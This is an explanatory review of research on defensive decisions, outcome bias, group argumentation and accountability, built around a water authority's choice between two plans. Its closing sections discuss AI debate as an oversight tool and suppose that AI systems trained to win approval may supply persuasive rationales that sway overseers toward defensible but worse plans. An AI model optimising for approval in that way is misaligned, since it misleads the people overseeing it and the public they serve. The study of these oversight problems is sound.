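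The participants who had to answer for their accuracy may have learned from feedback. Participants in the process group found out what had happened but didn't receive detailed accuracy scores until the season ended. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having to answer for accuracy from the effect of regularly seeing one's own accuracy score.

It is also unclear why process accountability did not work better. In all three groups, people were more accurate if they reported using the methods from the training course more often, and the process group had the strongest incentive to use them. Chang and colleagues suggest that having to defend their thinking may have made people self-conscious and less willing to experiment.

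### Better explanations, worse forecasts

Process accountability did help people share what they knew. The researchers removed the names and probabilities from participants' explanations and showed the explanations to other forecasters, who could revise their own estimates. Readers revised their estimates 10.6% of the time after reading an explanation from the process group, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group.

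About 85% of these revisions made the reader's forecast more accurate, and the average improvement was similar whichever group had written the explanation. At those rates, 1,000 readings of the process group's explanations would produce about 90 better forecasts, compared with about 70 for the outcome group's.

The process group wrote the most persuasive explanations but had the least accurate average forecast of the three groups. A board that judged these forecasters by their explanations could easily have trusted the wrong group. An organization that needs both good decisions and useful explanations has a reason to prefer the hybrid system, which came close to the best result on both.

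### Why did earlier experiments favor process accountability?

Patil and colleagues had already suggested that the laboratory results might not apply to real organizations. In most of the experiments, people under process accountability did not know what their evaluators considered a good procedure, so they had to anticipate many possible objections, much like people explaining an opinion to a stranger. Employees usually know which procedures their organization accepts, and can follow them without thinking much about whether those procedures work.

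The experiments may also have treated the two groups differently in ways that had little to do with process and outcome. People who answered for the process often expected an interview about how they had reached their decisions, which implied that their views mattered. Those who answered for the outcome often had no such interview, and in some studies received money for good results. Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability may have come from being treated with respect.

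Most experiments also lasted a single session, which was long enough for outcome accountability to put people under pressure but gave them little chance to learn from their results. Tournament participants had ten months and more than 130 questions to learn from. The process group also had published guidelines, which made its situation more like that of an employee with a manual. But Chang and colleagues tested only one version of each system, and they acknowledge that better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group.

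### When results come late

Someone who approves maintenance plans gets far less feedback than a forecaster in a tournament. Suppose two officials at similar authorities each approve one plan a year with the same benefit as Plan A. One checks the plans carefully, and each approved plan has a true shutdown risk of 2%. The other is careless, and each approved plan has a true risk of 8%, high enough to make Plan B the better choice. Over ten years, the careful official has an 18% chance of at least one shutdown, and the careless one has a 43% chance of none. There is a 35% chance that neither has a shutdown, which would make their shutdown records identical.

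Tetlock and Mellers describe similar problems in judging intelligence analysts. Nobody can check a forecast of a policy's effects if the government never adopts the policy. A correct warning can also look mistaken if people act on it and prevent the harm, as when an engineer's warning at the water authority leads to a repair that prevents a shutdown.

Chang and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold when people have fewer chances to learn from feedback. The board could create more chances by scoring predictions it can check sooner, such as the cost of each repair or the number of pump failures in the next month. These scores would show whether the official's estimates were generally reliable, but not directly whether the risk of a rare shutdown was 2% or 8%.

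The effect of accountability also depends on what the board counts as a good result or a good process. If the board punishes shutdowns and ignores lost benefits, outcome accountability favors Plan B. If it counts all costs and benefits, Plan A does better than Plan B's expected result 98% of the time. Process accountability can also favor either plan. The official can defend Plan A, even after a shutdown, if the board asks for a comparison of expected values, but can defend only Plan B if the board's rules forbid any avoidable risk of a shutdown.

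## How often do people knowingly choose second best to protect themselves?

An official may be convinced that Plan A is better and still approve Plan B because it would be easier to explain if something went wrong. Knowingly choosing a second-best option to protect oneself from blame is called a defensive decision. Many managers and doctors admit to making such decisions, but it is hard to say how common they are because only the person deciding knows which option they thought was best.

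### Knowing better

Decoys, the prominence effect and omission bias can all lead an official to believe that Plan B is the better choice. Such an official would approve it even if nobody could ever trace the decision back to them, whereas a defensive official who was sure of staying anonymous would approve Plan A. When the decision can be traced, both officials approve Plan B, so an observer can't tell them apart, and each costs the authority an average of 2 million.

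Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues (2021), in *Defensive decision making*, suggest that people may feel uncomfortable about a defensive decision and later persuade themselves that the option they rejected wasn't so good. If so, surveys will miss some defensive decisions because the people who made them no longer see them as defensive.

Defensive decisions also differ from risk aversion, because the choice that protects the chooser is sometimes the riskier one. *C. Y. A.* ("cover your ass"; Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) gives the example of investors before the 2008 financial crisis. A manager might have thought an investment was overvalued but bought it because everyone else did.

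The same could happen at the water authority. Suppose the official believes that Plan A's true risk of a shutdown is 8%, which would make it worth only 5 million, 1 million less than Plan B. If every neighboring authority has approved a similar plan, the official might still approve Plan A, because few people would question that choice after a shutdown.

### A survey of German managers

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer surveyed 950 managers at six levels of a large German public administration. They explained what a defensive decision was, then asked how many of the managers' 10 most important decisions in the past year "had a defensive component." The average was 2.5. Eighty percent reported at least one, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive.

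Some managers also gave examples. One kept a senior colleague to avoid a conflict, despite expecting this to harm the team. Parts of the team's services then stalled for 16 months. Another gave in to pressure from superiors and hired an internal candidate over a better-qualified outsider. Of the 298 relevant examples, 35% were about avoiding conflict and 19% about pressure from superiors.

Not every example fits the definition. One manager kept a poor IT contractor to avoid the effort of finding a new one, which has little to do with blame. The question was also broad, since a decision can have a defensive component and still be the one the manager thought best. The 2.5 figure is therefore better evidence of how often self-protection plays some part in important decisions than of how often managers knowingly choose second best.

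It is also unclear how well the 950 respondents represent the administration's roughly 20,000 managers. Each manager who received the invitation was supposed to pass it down a level, and Artinger and colleagues estimate that only about 1,500 to 2,700 people got it. They consider their results conservative, because superiors who expected embarrassing answers may not have forwarded the invitation and people tend to underreport defensive decisions. But managers unhappy with how the administration made decisions may have been more eager to respond. The question also described defensive decisions as frequent, which may have encouraged people to report them.

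Defensive decisions may be more common in other organizations. Marx-Fleck and colleagues report that management studies typically find two to five of the 10 most important decisions to be defensive. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Play it safe!* (2019) mentions preliminary findings that such decisions are even more widespread in private companies. It also notes that Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer co-founded a spin-off, Simply Rational, which may give them a commercial interest in the subject.

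Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams responded to failure by looking for its causes rather than for someone to blame. The correlation was −0.31, so this difference between teams accounted for about 10% of the variation in the number of defensive decisions. Managers who spoke up more to their superiors also reported slightly fewer defensive decisions.

A culture of blame could plausibly cause defensive decisions, but this survey can't establish that it does. Managers answered all the questions at once, and someone who felt bad about a defensive decision might have excused it by describing the team as quick to blame. Artinger and colleagues suspect that some managers used politics as a similar excuse. Some named politics as a cause of defensive decisions, but managers whose work was directly influenced by elected politicians reported no more defensive decisions than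 others did.

### Does a safer team make people less defensive?

Marx-Fleck and colleagues surveyed 187 employees in the United Kingdom about their working conditions and, six weeks later, about their decisions. Psychological safety is the shared belief that team members can take risks, such as admitting a mistake, without being punished. Employees who reported more of it were later less likely to say they avoided risky decisions, while those who feared losing their jobs were more likely to say so. Both correlations were weak, at −0.20 and 0.20.

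The questionnaire was a poor measure of defensive decisions, however. It included statements such as "I try to avoid risky decisions" and "I always check with my management before making decisions." Someone could agree with both without ever having rejected an option they thought was better. The researchers say that defensive decisions are not just risk aversion, but most of the questionnaire's items don't separate the two.

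An experiment in *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about causes. It gave 315 managers in a large organization scenarios that varied in psychological safety and in "authentic leadership," which roughly means that leaders are open and act on their stated values. Managers made more defensive decisions when both were low. Authentic leadership made up for a lack of safety, but made no further difference when the team was already safe.

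These decisions were imagined, and managers may be less brave at work. The researchers also estimated that defensive decisions cost the organization opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue. They call this a first estimate, and it depends on assigning a value to outcomes that never happened.

### Tests that protect the doctor

Doctors practice defensive medicine when they order tests or treatments, or avoid risky patients, mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits and complaints. In a 2005 survey led by David Studdert, which Marx-Fleck and colleagues cite, 93% of 824 American physicians said they did this.

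In *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan*, 84% of 211 physicians reported at least one kind of defensive behavior "sometimes" or more often. This figure doesn't measure how often doctors act defensively. Only about 20% said they usually or always ordered unnecessary tests, and 65% said they never performed unnecessary invasive procedures.

Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied doctors' behavior rather than surveying them. Active-duty members of the US military cannot sue over negligent care at military hospitals, but they can sue civilian providers, and their families can sue either. The researchers compared these groups and also studied what happened when hospitals on military bases closed. They found "suggestive evidence" that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital patients by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients' health.

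Diagnostic testing was 22% lower among patients who couldn't sue, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Its caveats are that military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary, and that active-duty patients are unusually healthy.

This is the best evidence here that fear of blame changes real decisions. But it does not show that doctors knowingly chose worse care, because a doctor who worries about being sued may come to believe the extra test is worthwhile.

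Estimates of the total cost differ widely. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer cite 30% of American health spending, a figure from the company Jackson Healthcare, while Marx-Fleck and colleagues cite 2% to 3%, or about $46 billion a year. The lower figure fits the military results much better.

Interviews suggest why the subject is so hard to measure. *Defensive healthcare practice* (Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 studies in which doctors, midwives and other clinicians talked about their work. Many thought defensive practice was widespread, but few could name specific treatments that were clearly defensive. Their most common example was excessive record-keeping. Clinicians can also reasonably disagree about whether an extra test is defensive or just careful. MPS Foundation points out that even the existence of defensive medicine remains controversial after at least 1,000 journal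 articles on it.

Lawsuits may not be the main fear either. Lorenc and colleagues found that relatively few clinicians mentioned having faced a lawsuit or complaint. In *A qualitative interview study of Australian physicians on defensive practice*, doctors described criticism from colleagues as a stronger influence than legal claims. One said it was harder to talk about "our fear of looking bad in front of each other." The same doctor added that someone who has ordered every imaginable test can easily say a bad result wasn't their fault.

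### Why do people punish good decisions that end badly?

Officials have more to fear because people often judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker could have known at the time. Psychologists call this outcome bias. In the first experiment Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported in 1988, 20 students rated medical decisions and gave the same decision a higher rating when the patient did well.

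Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of this experiment online with 692 people. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Some participants learned that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed. They then rated the decision to operate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

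| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Failure lowered the physician's rating more than the patient's, which is discouraging for the official at the water authority, who also decides for other people. But the average rating stayed above zero even after failure, so participants as a group still approved of the decision, though less strongly.

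Most participants thought the outcome should count, but the 44 who thought it should not were also influenced by it, giving average ratings of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. When participants read that the operation had failed, they were also slightly less likely to think that most people would have chosen it. An official who defends a decision by saying that anyone would have done the same may therefore be less convincing after a bad outcome, which is when the defence is needed.

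The replication used only one medical case. It also had no group that rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from blame for failure and how much from credit for success. Aiyer and colleagues do cite some evidence from outside the laboratory, a study in which basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was too narrow to be informative.

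Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. Suppose half of all officials are careful and approve plans with a true shutdown risk of 2%, while the other half are careless and approve plans with a true risk of 8%. If a plan leads to a shutdown, there is an 80% chance that a careless official approved it, so the board has good reason to investigate. But if it finds that the official's 2% estimate was sound, it has no reason to hold the shutdown against them. Participants in the bypass experiment already knew the risk, so the outcome gave them little new information about the decision.

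### How much blame does it take?

A simple model illustrates how fear of blame could change the official's choice. Suppose the official receives 0.1 units of credit for each million of expected net value, and suffers a personal loss of b units if a shutdown occurs. Plan A has an expected net value of 8 million and a 2% risk of a shutdown, while Plan B is worth 6 million and has no such risk:

Official's payoff from Plan A = 0.1 × 8 − 0.02 × b = 0.8 − 0.02b

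Official's payoff from Plan B = 0.1 × 6 = 0.6

The payoffs are equal when b is 10. If b is higher, the official does better personally by approving Plan B, although Plan A is worth 2 million more to the authority.

Suppose one unit is worth $10,000 to the official. Plan A then brings credit worth $8,000 and Plan B brings $6,000. The official will switch to Plan B if a shutdown would cost them personally more than $100,000, as losing a job easily could.

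When b is 10, the official acts as if a shutdown would cost the authority 150 million instead of 50 million. Someone who sincerely believed the higher figure would make the same choice, so the board can't tell from the choice alone whether it was defensive.

The point at which the official switches depends on the credit and the risk:

Switching point = credit per million × Plan A's lead over Plan B in millions ÷ chance of a shutdown

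The table shows the value of b above which the official switches to Plan B.

| Chance of a shutdown | Plan A's lead | Credit of 0.05 per million | Credit of 0.1 per million | Credit of 0.2 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 million | 12.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 2% | 2 million | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 4% | 1 million | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 |

Doubling the credit doubles the amount of blame the official will risk. Doubling the chance of a shutdown from 2% to 4% cuts that amount by three-quarters, because it halves Plan A's lead and makes blame twice as likely. If the board gives no credit for expected value, perhaps because it never sees the calculation, even the smallest personal loss makes the official prefer Plan B.

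Real officials don't calculate their payoffs this way, and the clinicians' interviews suggest that fear of blame is often vague. Many officials also care about the public, which adds to their payoff from choosing the better plan.

Some people protect themselves without changing their choice. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer describe managers who have already made up their minds but hire a consulting firm so that they can blame it if the decision fails. This is also a defensive decision, because the organization pays for advice the manager doesn't need.

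Paying a consultant to protect the official can still leave the authority better off than choosing the worse plan. Suppose b is 15, so the official would approve Plan B. A consultant charges the authority 500,000 to endorse Plan A, and the endorsement reduces b to 5. Plan A is worth 7.5 million after the fee, and the official's payoff from it is 0.75 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.65, which is more than the 0.6 from Plan B. The official therefore hires the consultant and approves Plan A. The authority ends up 1.5 million better off than under Plan B, but 500,000 worse off than if the official had approved Plan A without the consultant.

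## Do groups decide better when their members must argue for their views?

An official who approves a plan alone may never hear a good argument for the other one. A group can supply that argument if a member disagrees and speaks up. The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber have proposed a theory of why this should help. The evidence supports their theory well when one person can show another that an answer is right, but it is much less clear for choices like the one between Plan A and Plan B.

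### Reasoning as a way to convince people

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber proposed that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could convince one another and judge one another's arguments. People often assume instead that it exists to help individuals correct their mistakes. Mercier and Sperber developed their idea in a 2017 book, *The Enigma of Reason*. By reasoning they mean finding or weighing explicit reasons for a conclusion, so recognizing a face doesn't count.

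*The Argumentative Theory* (Mercier, 2016) gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. She may ignore Martin if he just tells her to take line B, but she will probably change her plans if he adds that line A wasn't working that morning. Arguments let people accept useful information that they wouldn't accept on trust alone.

This view predicts that people will be biased when they produce reasons, because someone who wants to convince a listener needs arguments for their own side. They should also be lazy, because it takes less effort to start with a passable argument and improve it after an objection than to foresee every objection. Listeners lose out if they believe everything, but also if they reject good information, so they should be demanding and still able to recognize a strong argument against their own view.

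A person thinking alone has nobody to raise objections. If they have a firm opinion, they will collect weak arguments for it and become too confident. If they are torn, they will lean toward the option they can most easily find arguments for.

Mercier and Sperber cite reason-based choice, which their theory predicts, because it is hard to explain if reasoning exists to produce good decisions. In one of their examples, people chose between a small heart-shaped chocolate worth 50 cents and a larger cockroach-shaped one worth $2. Sixty-eight percent chose the cockroach, although 54% thought they would enjoy the heart more. Size and price are easy reasons to give for a choice, while disgust at a chocolate's shape seems irrational.

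Mercier and Sperber go too far in saying that choosing the cockroach-shaped chocolate was certainly wrong, since someone might reasonably want more chocolate. They also concede that reasoning usually leads to good decisions, because better decisions tend to be easier to justify. Reason-based choice is weaker support for their theory than it seemed in 2011, because large replications have since cast doubt on the research on deferral.

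### Are people harder on other people's arguments?

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tricked people into judging their own arguments as if they were someone else's. In the first experiment, 237 Americans solved five logic problems online and explained their answers. They then saw each problem again with an answer and argument that supposedly came from another person. For one problem, the argument was their own, and the researchers told participants they had originally given a different answer.

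Afterward, 53% of participants said they had noticed the switch, and the main analysis excluded them. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument, and rejection was more common when the argument supported a wrong answer (66%) than a right one (41%). In a second experiment, 58% rejected their own argument.

People were therefore more critical of an argument when they thought it was someone else's, and somewhat better at telling good arguments from bad ones. But they still rejected four in ten of their own sound arguments, perhaps because some stuck to the answer they believed they had given. People who had solved the problem were more likely to notice the switch, so the analysis left out many of the better reasoners.

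Political arguments are harder to judge fairly. *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, a 2024 paper, cites several studies in which people rated everyday arguments as better when they agreed with the conclusion. PsyPost's *people struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes two experiments in which whether an argument matched people's beliefs affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did.

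Mercier's explanation for such resistance is that people judge the argument fairly but then think of counterarguments that nobody is there to answer. This could explain why they don't change their minds, but it explains less well why they give the argument itself a low rating. Mercier's 2016 review leaves open whether existing beliefs bias that first evaluation. Distrust of the speaker may matter less. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people seemed to evaluate equally strong arguments the same way whether they came from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources.

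### The four-card problem

The best-known evidence for group reasoning comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule "If there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other"?

The right answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but the 4 can't break the rule whatever is on its back.

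David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 9% of college students solved the problem alone, compared with 75% of groups. Later studies found smaller improvements, from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%.

Groups do better partly because they are more likely to include someone who knows the answer. If 9% of people can solve the problem alone, a group of five has a 38% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of six has a 43% chance. Even if that person always convinced the others, far fewer than 75% of groups would solve the problem. Some groups must have worked out an answer that no member had at the start, for instance by rejecting one wrong answer after another.

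According to Mercier and Sperber, transcripts show that most members changed their minds only after someone had thoroughly convinced them. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), they said that people in groups still produce biased and lazy arguments, and that the groups succeed because of how members judge each other's arguments.

### Do the best arguments win, or the most confident people?

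A member who knows the answer may also sound more confident, so the others might be swayed by confidence rather than arguments. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier tried to separate these effects with another puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one?

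The answer is yes, though most people say it is impossible to tell without knowing whether Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

In one experiment, 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer to a puzzle read a short argument for the right one, with no sign of how confident its author was. Thirty-nine percent changed their answer, and those who had been surest of the wrong answer were as likely to change as the rest. None of the 19 people who had solved the puzzle switched after reading an argument for the wrong answer. When the researchers altered the puzzle so that the argument for the original right answer no longer worked, it misled only one of 26 people.

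The researchers then had Swiss students and French fifth graders solve problems alone and again in groups. The last column of the table covers groups in which at least one member had already found the right answer.

| Problem | Correct alone | Correct after discussion | Groups that adopted a member's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married people (students) | 22% | 63% | 11 of 11 |
| First arithmetic problem (children) | 7% | 31% | 6 of 6 |
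| Second arithmetic problem (children) | 13% | 61% | 8 of 9 |
| Stamp collector (children) | 25% | 56% | 8 of 13 |

In four of the 11 student groups, the most confident member had the wrong answer, but the group still chose the right one. The researchers excluded another group in which one member had solved the problem but the group answered "cannot be determined," because it argued that a widowed person might count as neither married nor unmarried. If that group were counted as a failure, 11 of 12 groups would have succeeded.

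On the stamp problem, by contrast, which asks for the profit from a series of purchases and sales, confident children often won the others over to a wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues suggest that children who knew better found it hard to contradict them. They also cite a 1997 study of pairs solving easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right gave the right answer, but seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong adopted the wrong answer. In other research, people who alone had the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they were unsure of it.

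Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose problems in which arguments were most likely to matter. Their experiments show that a good argument can outweigh confidence, but a board can't count on this in every discussion.

### When nobody can prove the answer

Choosing between Plan A and Plan B is only partly like solving these puzzles. Other members can use simple arithmetic to correct a board member who overlooks how unlikely a shutdown is, but they can't use it to decide how to weigh an interruption of the water supply against money.

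Mercier cites studies in which discussion also improved forecasts, medical diagnoses, judicial decisions and the detection of lies. These improvements were roughly 30% at most, whereas discussion nearly tripled the success rate on the puzzle about married people. Forecasts and diagnoses also eventually prove right or wrong, unlike a judgment about the value of an uninterrupted supply.

Mercier and Sperber expect groups to favor good arguments in such cases too, though they accept that the group's answer may still be wrong. This is a serious problem when one option is easier to defend than the other. They report that when a question's wording affects the answer, groups tend to choose the answer supported by the strongest reasons rather than average their members' first reactions. Since Plan B is easier to defend, a discussion could make the board more likely to choose it.

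Discussion can also make a group more extreme, an effect psychologists call group polarization. If all five board members already lean toward Plan B, one may mention the shutdown, another the complaints that would follow and a third the newspapers. Each member leaves with more reasons for Plan B, none of which anyone has examined. Mercier and Sperber reply that this happens when people who already agree debate, and that discussion often brings divided members closer together. The reply is fair, but they acknowledge that committees often have to discuss matters on which everyone agrees.

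Groups also tend to neglect information that only one member has. Suppose three board members all know the same two points in favor of Plan B, and each knows a different point in favor of Plan A. Each member knows more points for Plan B than for Plan A, but together they know three for Plan A and only two for Plan B. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups in this position were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information.

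Disagreement seems to help here as well. In a 2006 study, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile about job candidates. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began with different preferences did better, even when nobody initially preferred the best candidate, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively.

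### Does it matter why reasoning evolved?

The claim about evolution is the hardest part of the theory to test. Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, objects that Mercier and Sperber never adequately show that people gain an evolutionary advantage by persuading others of their beliefs. If a hunter is wrong about where the deer are, for example, convincing the camp may leave everyone hungry, including the hunter.

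Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but holds that people later adapted it to reflection and important decisions. Mercier and Sperber don't rule this out. They claim only that argument is reasoning's main function, because this explains why people reason so one-sidedly. They also admit that other theories can yield most of their predictions, so confirming those predictions in experiments can't establish the evolutionary account. This doesn't matter to a board deciding how to run its meetings, which needs only the predictions about behavior.

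### Reporting to a superior and arguing with equals

An official who sends the board a written justification has to produce arguments but may never have to respond to opposing ones. According to Mercier and Sperber's theory, reasoning is most biased in this situation. In experiments on accountability, people who had already stated an opinion mainly defended it, which fits the theory.

*Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) offers more direct evidence that the exchange itself matters. In large groups, the correct but surprising answer to a reasoning problem spread when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. Results from the puzzle about married people also suggest that discussion helps. A single written argument convinced 39% of those who had answered incorrectly,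 while face-to-face groups that included someone who had solved the puzzle nearly always ended up with the right answer, although the two experiments involved different kinds of people.

The benefit of discussion may also depend on who makes the final decision. In an experiment with 176 groups, discussion improved reasoning more when members decided together than when they were only consulted.

The evidence therefore favors an exchange of arguments over one-way justification when members can check the answer, such as whether the 2% estimate is sound. Researchers have not made the same comparison for tradeoffs between values. An exchange may still help there by showing what each plan would sacrifice, even if it can't show how much each sacrifice matters.

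Mercier (2025), in *Reasoning and Argumentation*, concludes that discussion helps when people disagree but have common incentives. A board can fall short of either condition. If every member mainly wants to avoid blame for a shutdown, they share an incentive, but it gives them no reason to look for the plan that serves the public best. And if the official's career depends on the chair, the official may treat the discussion as another report to a superior.

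### Debates between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone would recognize it when the opposing system pointed it out. Like Mercier and Sperber's theory, the proposal relies on a difference between producing and judging arguments.

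In early experiments, judges answered questions about stories they could not read in full. Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

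In a later experiment, judges assessed claims they already had opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from one. The benefit was larger for people with mainstream views than for skeptics, which is another sign that existing beliefs affect how people judge arguments.

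All three experiments used questions with known answers, so their results apply better to checking facts about a plan than to choosing between plans. At the water authority, one system could argue that the 2% estimate is too low and another could defend it, each citing inspection records that the official can look up. If the systems argued about which plan to approve, the one defending Plan B would have the easier case.

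## Will accountable approvers pick the AI plan that is easiest to defend?

An AI system can write both a plan and the argument for it. An official who has to answer to a board might therefore approve the plan with the best argument, even when another plan would serve the public better. The case for expecting this has four premises:

1. Approvers cannot check everything that matters about a plan.
2. They answer to people who notice a plan's stated reasons and visible failures more easily than the lost benefits of a rejected plan.
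3. A ready-made rationale makes a decision easier to defend.
4. AI systems will supply such rationales if developers train them to win approval, or if organizations keep using the ones whose plans win it.

Together, these premises imply that accountable approvers will sometimes choose a defensible plan over the best one. They don't imply that this will be common, because the best plan is often also the easiest to defend. Some of the premises also have much more evidence than others.

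### Approvers cannot check everything

MIT Solve, which connects startups with funding for social projects, received more than 2,900 applications in 2025. It says that reviewing them by hand would have taken over 190 hours, or about four minutes each. The official at the water authority has more time than that, but can't inspect every pump or rebuild the model behind the 2% estimate.

Better AI systems could make checking harder. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that as an AI system does more of the work, its reviewer has less first-hand knowledge of it and is less able to notice errors. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on how organizations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee AI systems as the systems become more reliable.

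Suppose checking a plan takes an official $500 worth of effort and always reveals any error. If one plan in 20 contains an error, a reward of $10,000 for each error found would just compensate for the effort on average. If only one plan in 1,000 contains an error, the reward would have to be $500,000.

Requiring a human signature does not solve this. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) study how people oversee AI agents in scientific settings and argue that the agents require more than a human in the loop. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, specifies that human reviewers need the time, authority and information to correct the system.

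Expertise helps people notice when AI advice is wrong. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts diagnosing skin cancer deferred to AI advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch the errors. But an official who approves many kinds of plans will be closer to a non-expert on some of them.

This premise is therefore well supported, but it doesn't show that approvers will rely on the rationale. They could instead look at the proposer's record or test a few claims at random. The rationale has the advantage of already being in front of them.

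### Nobody sees what a rejected plan would have achieved

*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a company screening ideas rejects a good one, nobody builds the product, so nobody finds out how well it would have sold. The 3 million that the authority forgoes under Plan B is hidden in the same way, whereas a shutdown under Plan A would be obvious and, as the bypass experiment suggests, would count against the official.

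The premise is weaker where someone can compare the plan the official chose with the ones the official rejected. A neighboring authority might adopt Plan A and publish its savings, or an auditor might ask for the expected value of every rejected plan.

An AI recommendation can also create a new kind of visible failure, which is overruling advice that proves correct. Suppose a physician overrules an AI system that recommended a biopsy, and the patient turns out to have cancer. The medical record now shows that the physician rejected a written warning, which a patient's lawyer could use. If the physician had ordered an unnecessary biopsy on the system's advice, the record would have contained a reason for ordering it. A physician who fears a lawsuit might therefore follow the advice even against their own judgment.

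Whether courts would treat the two physicians differently could depend on what other competent physicians would have done. The comparison of patients who could and couldn't sue the military suggests that fear of liability can affect care even before any court decides. But the experiments on loan errors suggest that following an AI system may offer less protection than following a colleague.

### A field experiment with written rationales

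The most relevant evidence on ready-made rationales comes from a field experiment at MIT Solve, which Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about whether a proposal should go on to the next round of a competition. There were 48 proposals, all for improving access to health care.

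An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports that the researchers drew the 48 proposals at random from 531 submissions. They recruited 72 people connected with MIT Solve, such as its staff and outside reviewers, and 156 students and recent graduates. Some later summaries misleadingly call all 228 "experienced evaluators."

The researchers had the language model GPT-4 judge every proposal against MIT Solve's five criteria. Three criteria were fairly factual, such as whether the team had at least a prototype. The other two called for more judgment, such as whether the proposal was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The model recommended passing 20 proposals and rejecting 28.

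Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI recommendation, an AI recommendation on each criterion, or the same recommendations with a written rationale. They could always read the full proposal, and a timer counted down from two and a half minutes.

The table shows how often evaluators made the decision the model recommended. Those in the first column had not seen the recommendation, so their rate of agreement shows how often people and the model agreed independently.

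| Model's recommendation | No advice shown | Advice only | Advice with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| Reject on a criterion that called for judgment | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Most of the change came from the advice itself. Adding a rationale made no difference when the model recommended passing a proposal or rejecting one on factual grounds. It had a clear effect only when the model recommended rejection on a criterion that required judgment. Evaluators working alone usually disagreed with the model about those proposals, but most of those who read its rationale followed its recommendation.

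### Did the rationales lead to worse decisions?

The study's findings on accuracy changed between versions. The earlier version reported that evaluators who saw only the AI's advice selected better proposals, as judged by outside experts, than those who also saw rationales or those who worked alone. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI advice did better than evaluators working alone, and adding rationales made no further improvement.

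Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the latest version, which is closer to the earliest. It concludes that advice alone improved decisions but advice with a rationale did not, because the rationales led evaluators to reject more of the proposals that experts thought should pass. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the rationales also led evaluators to pass fewer of the proposals that the experts would have rejected.

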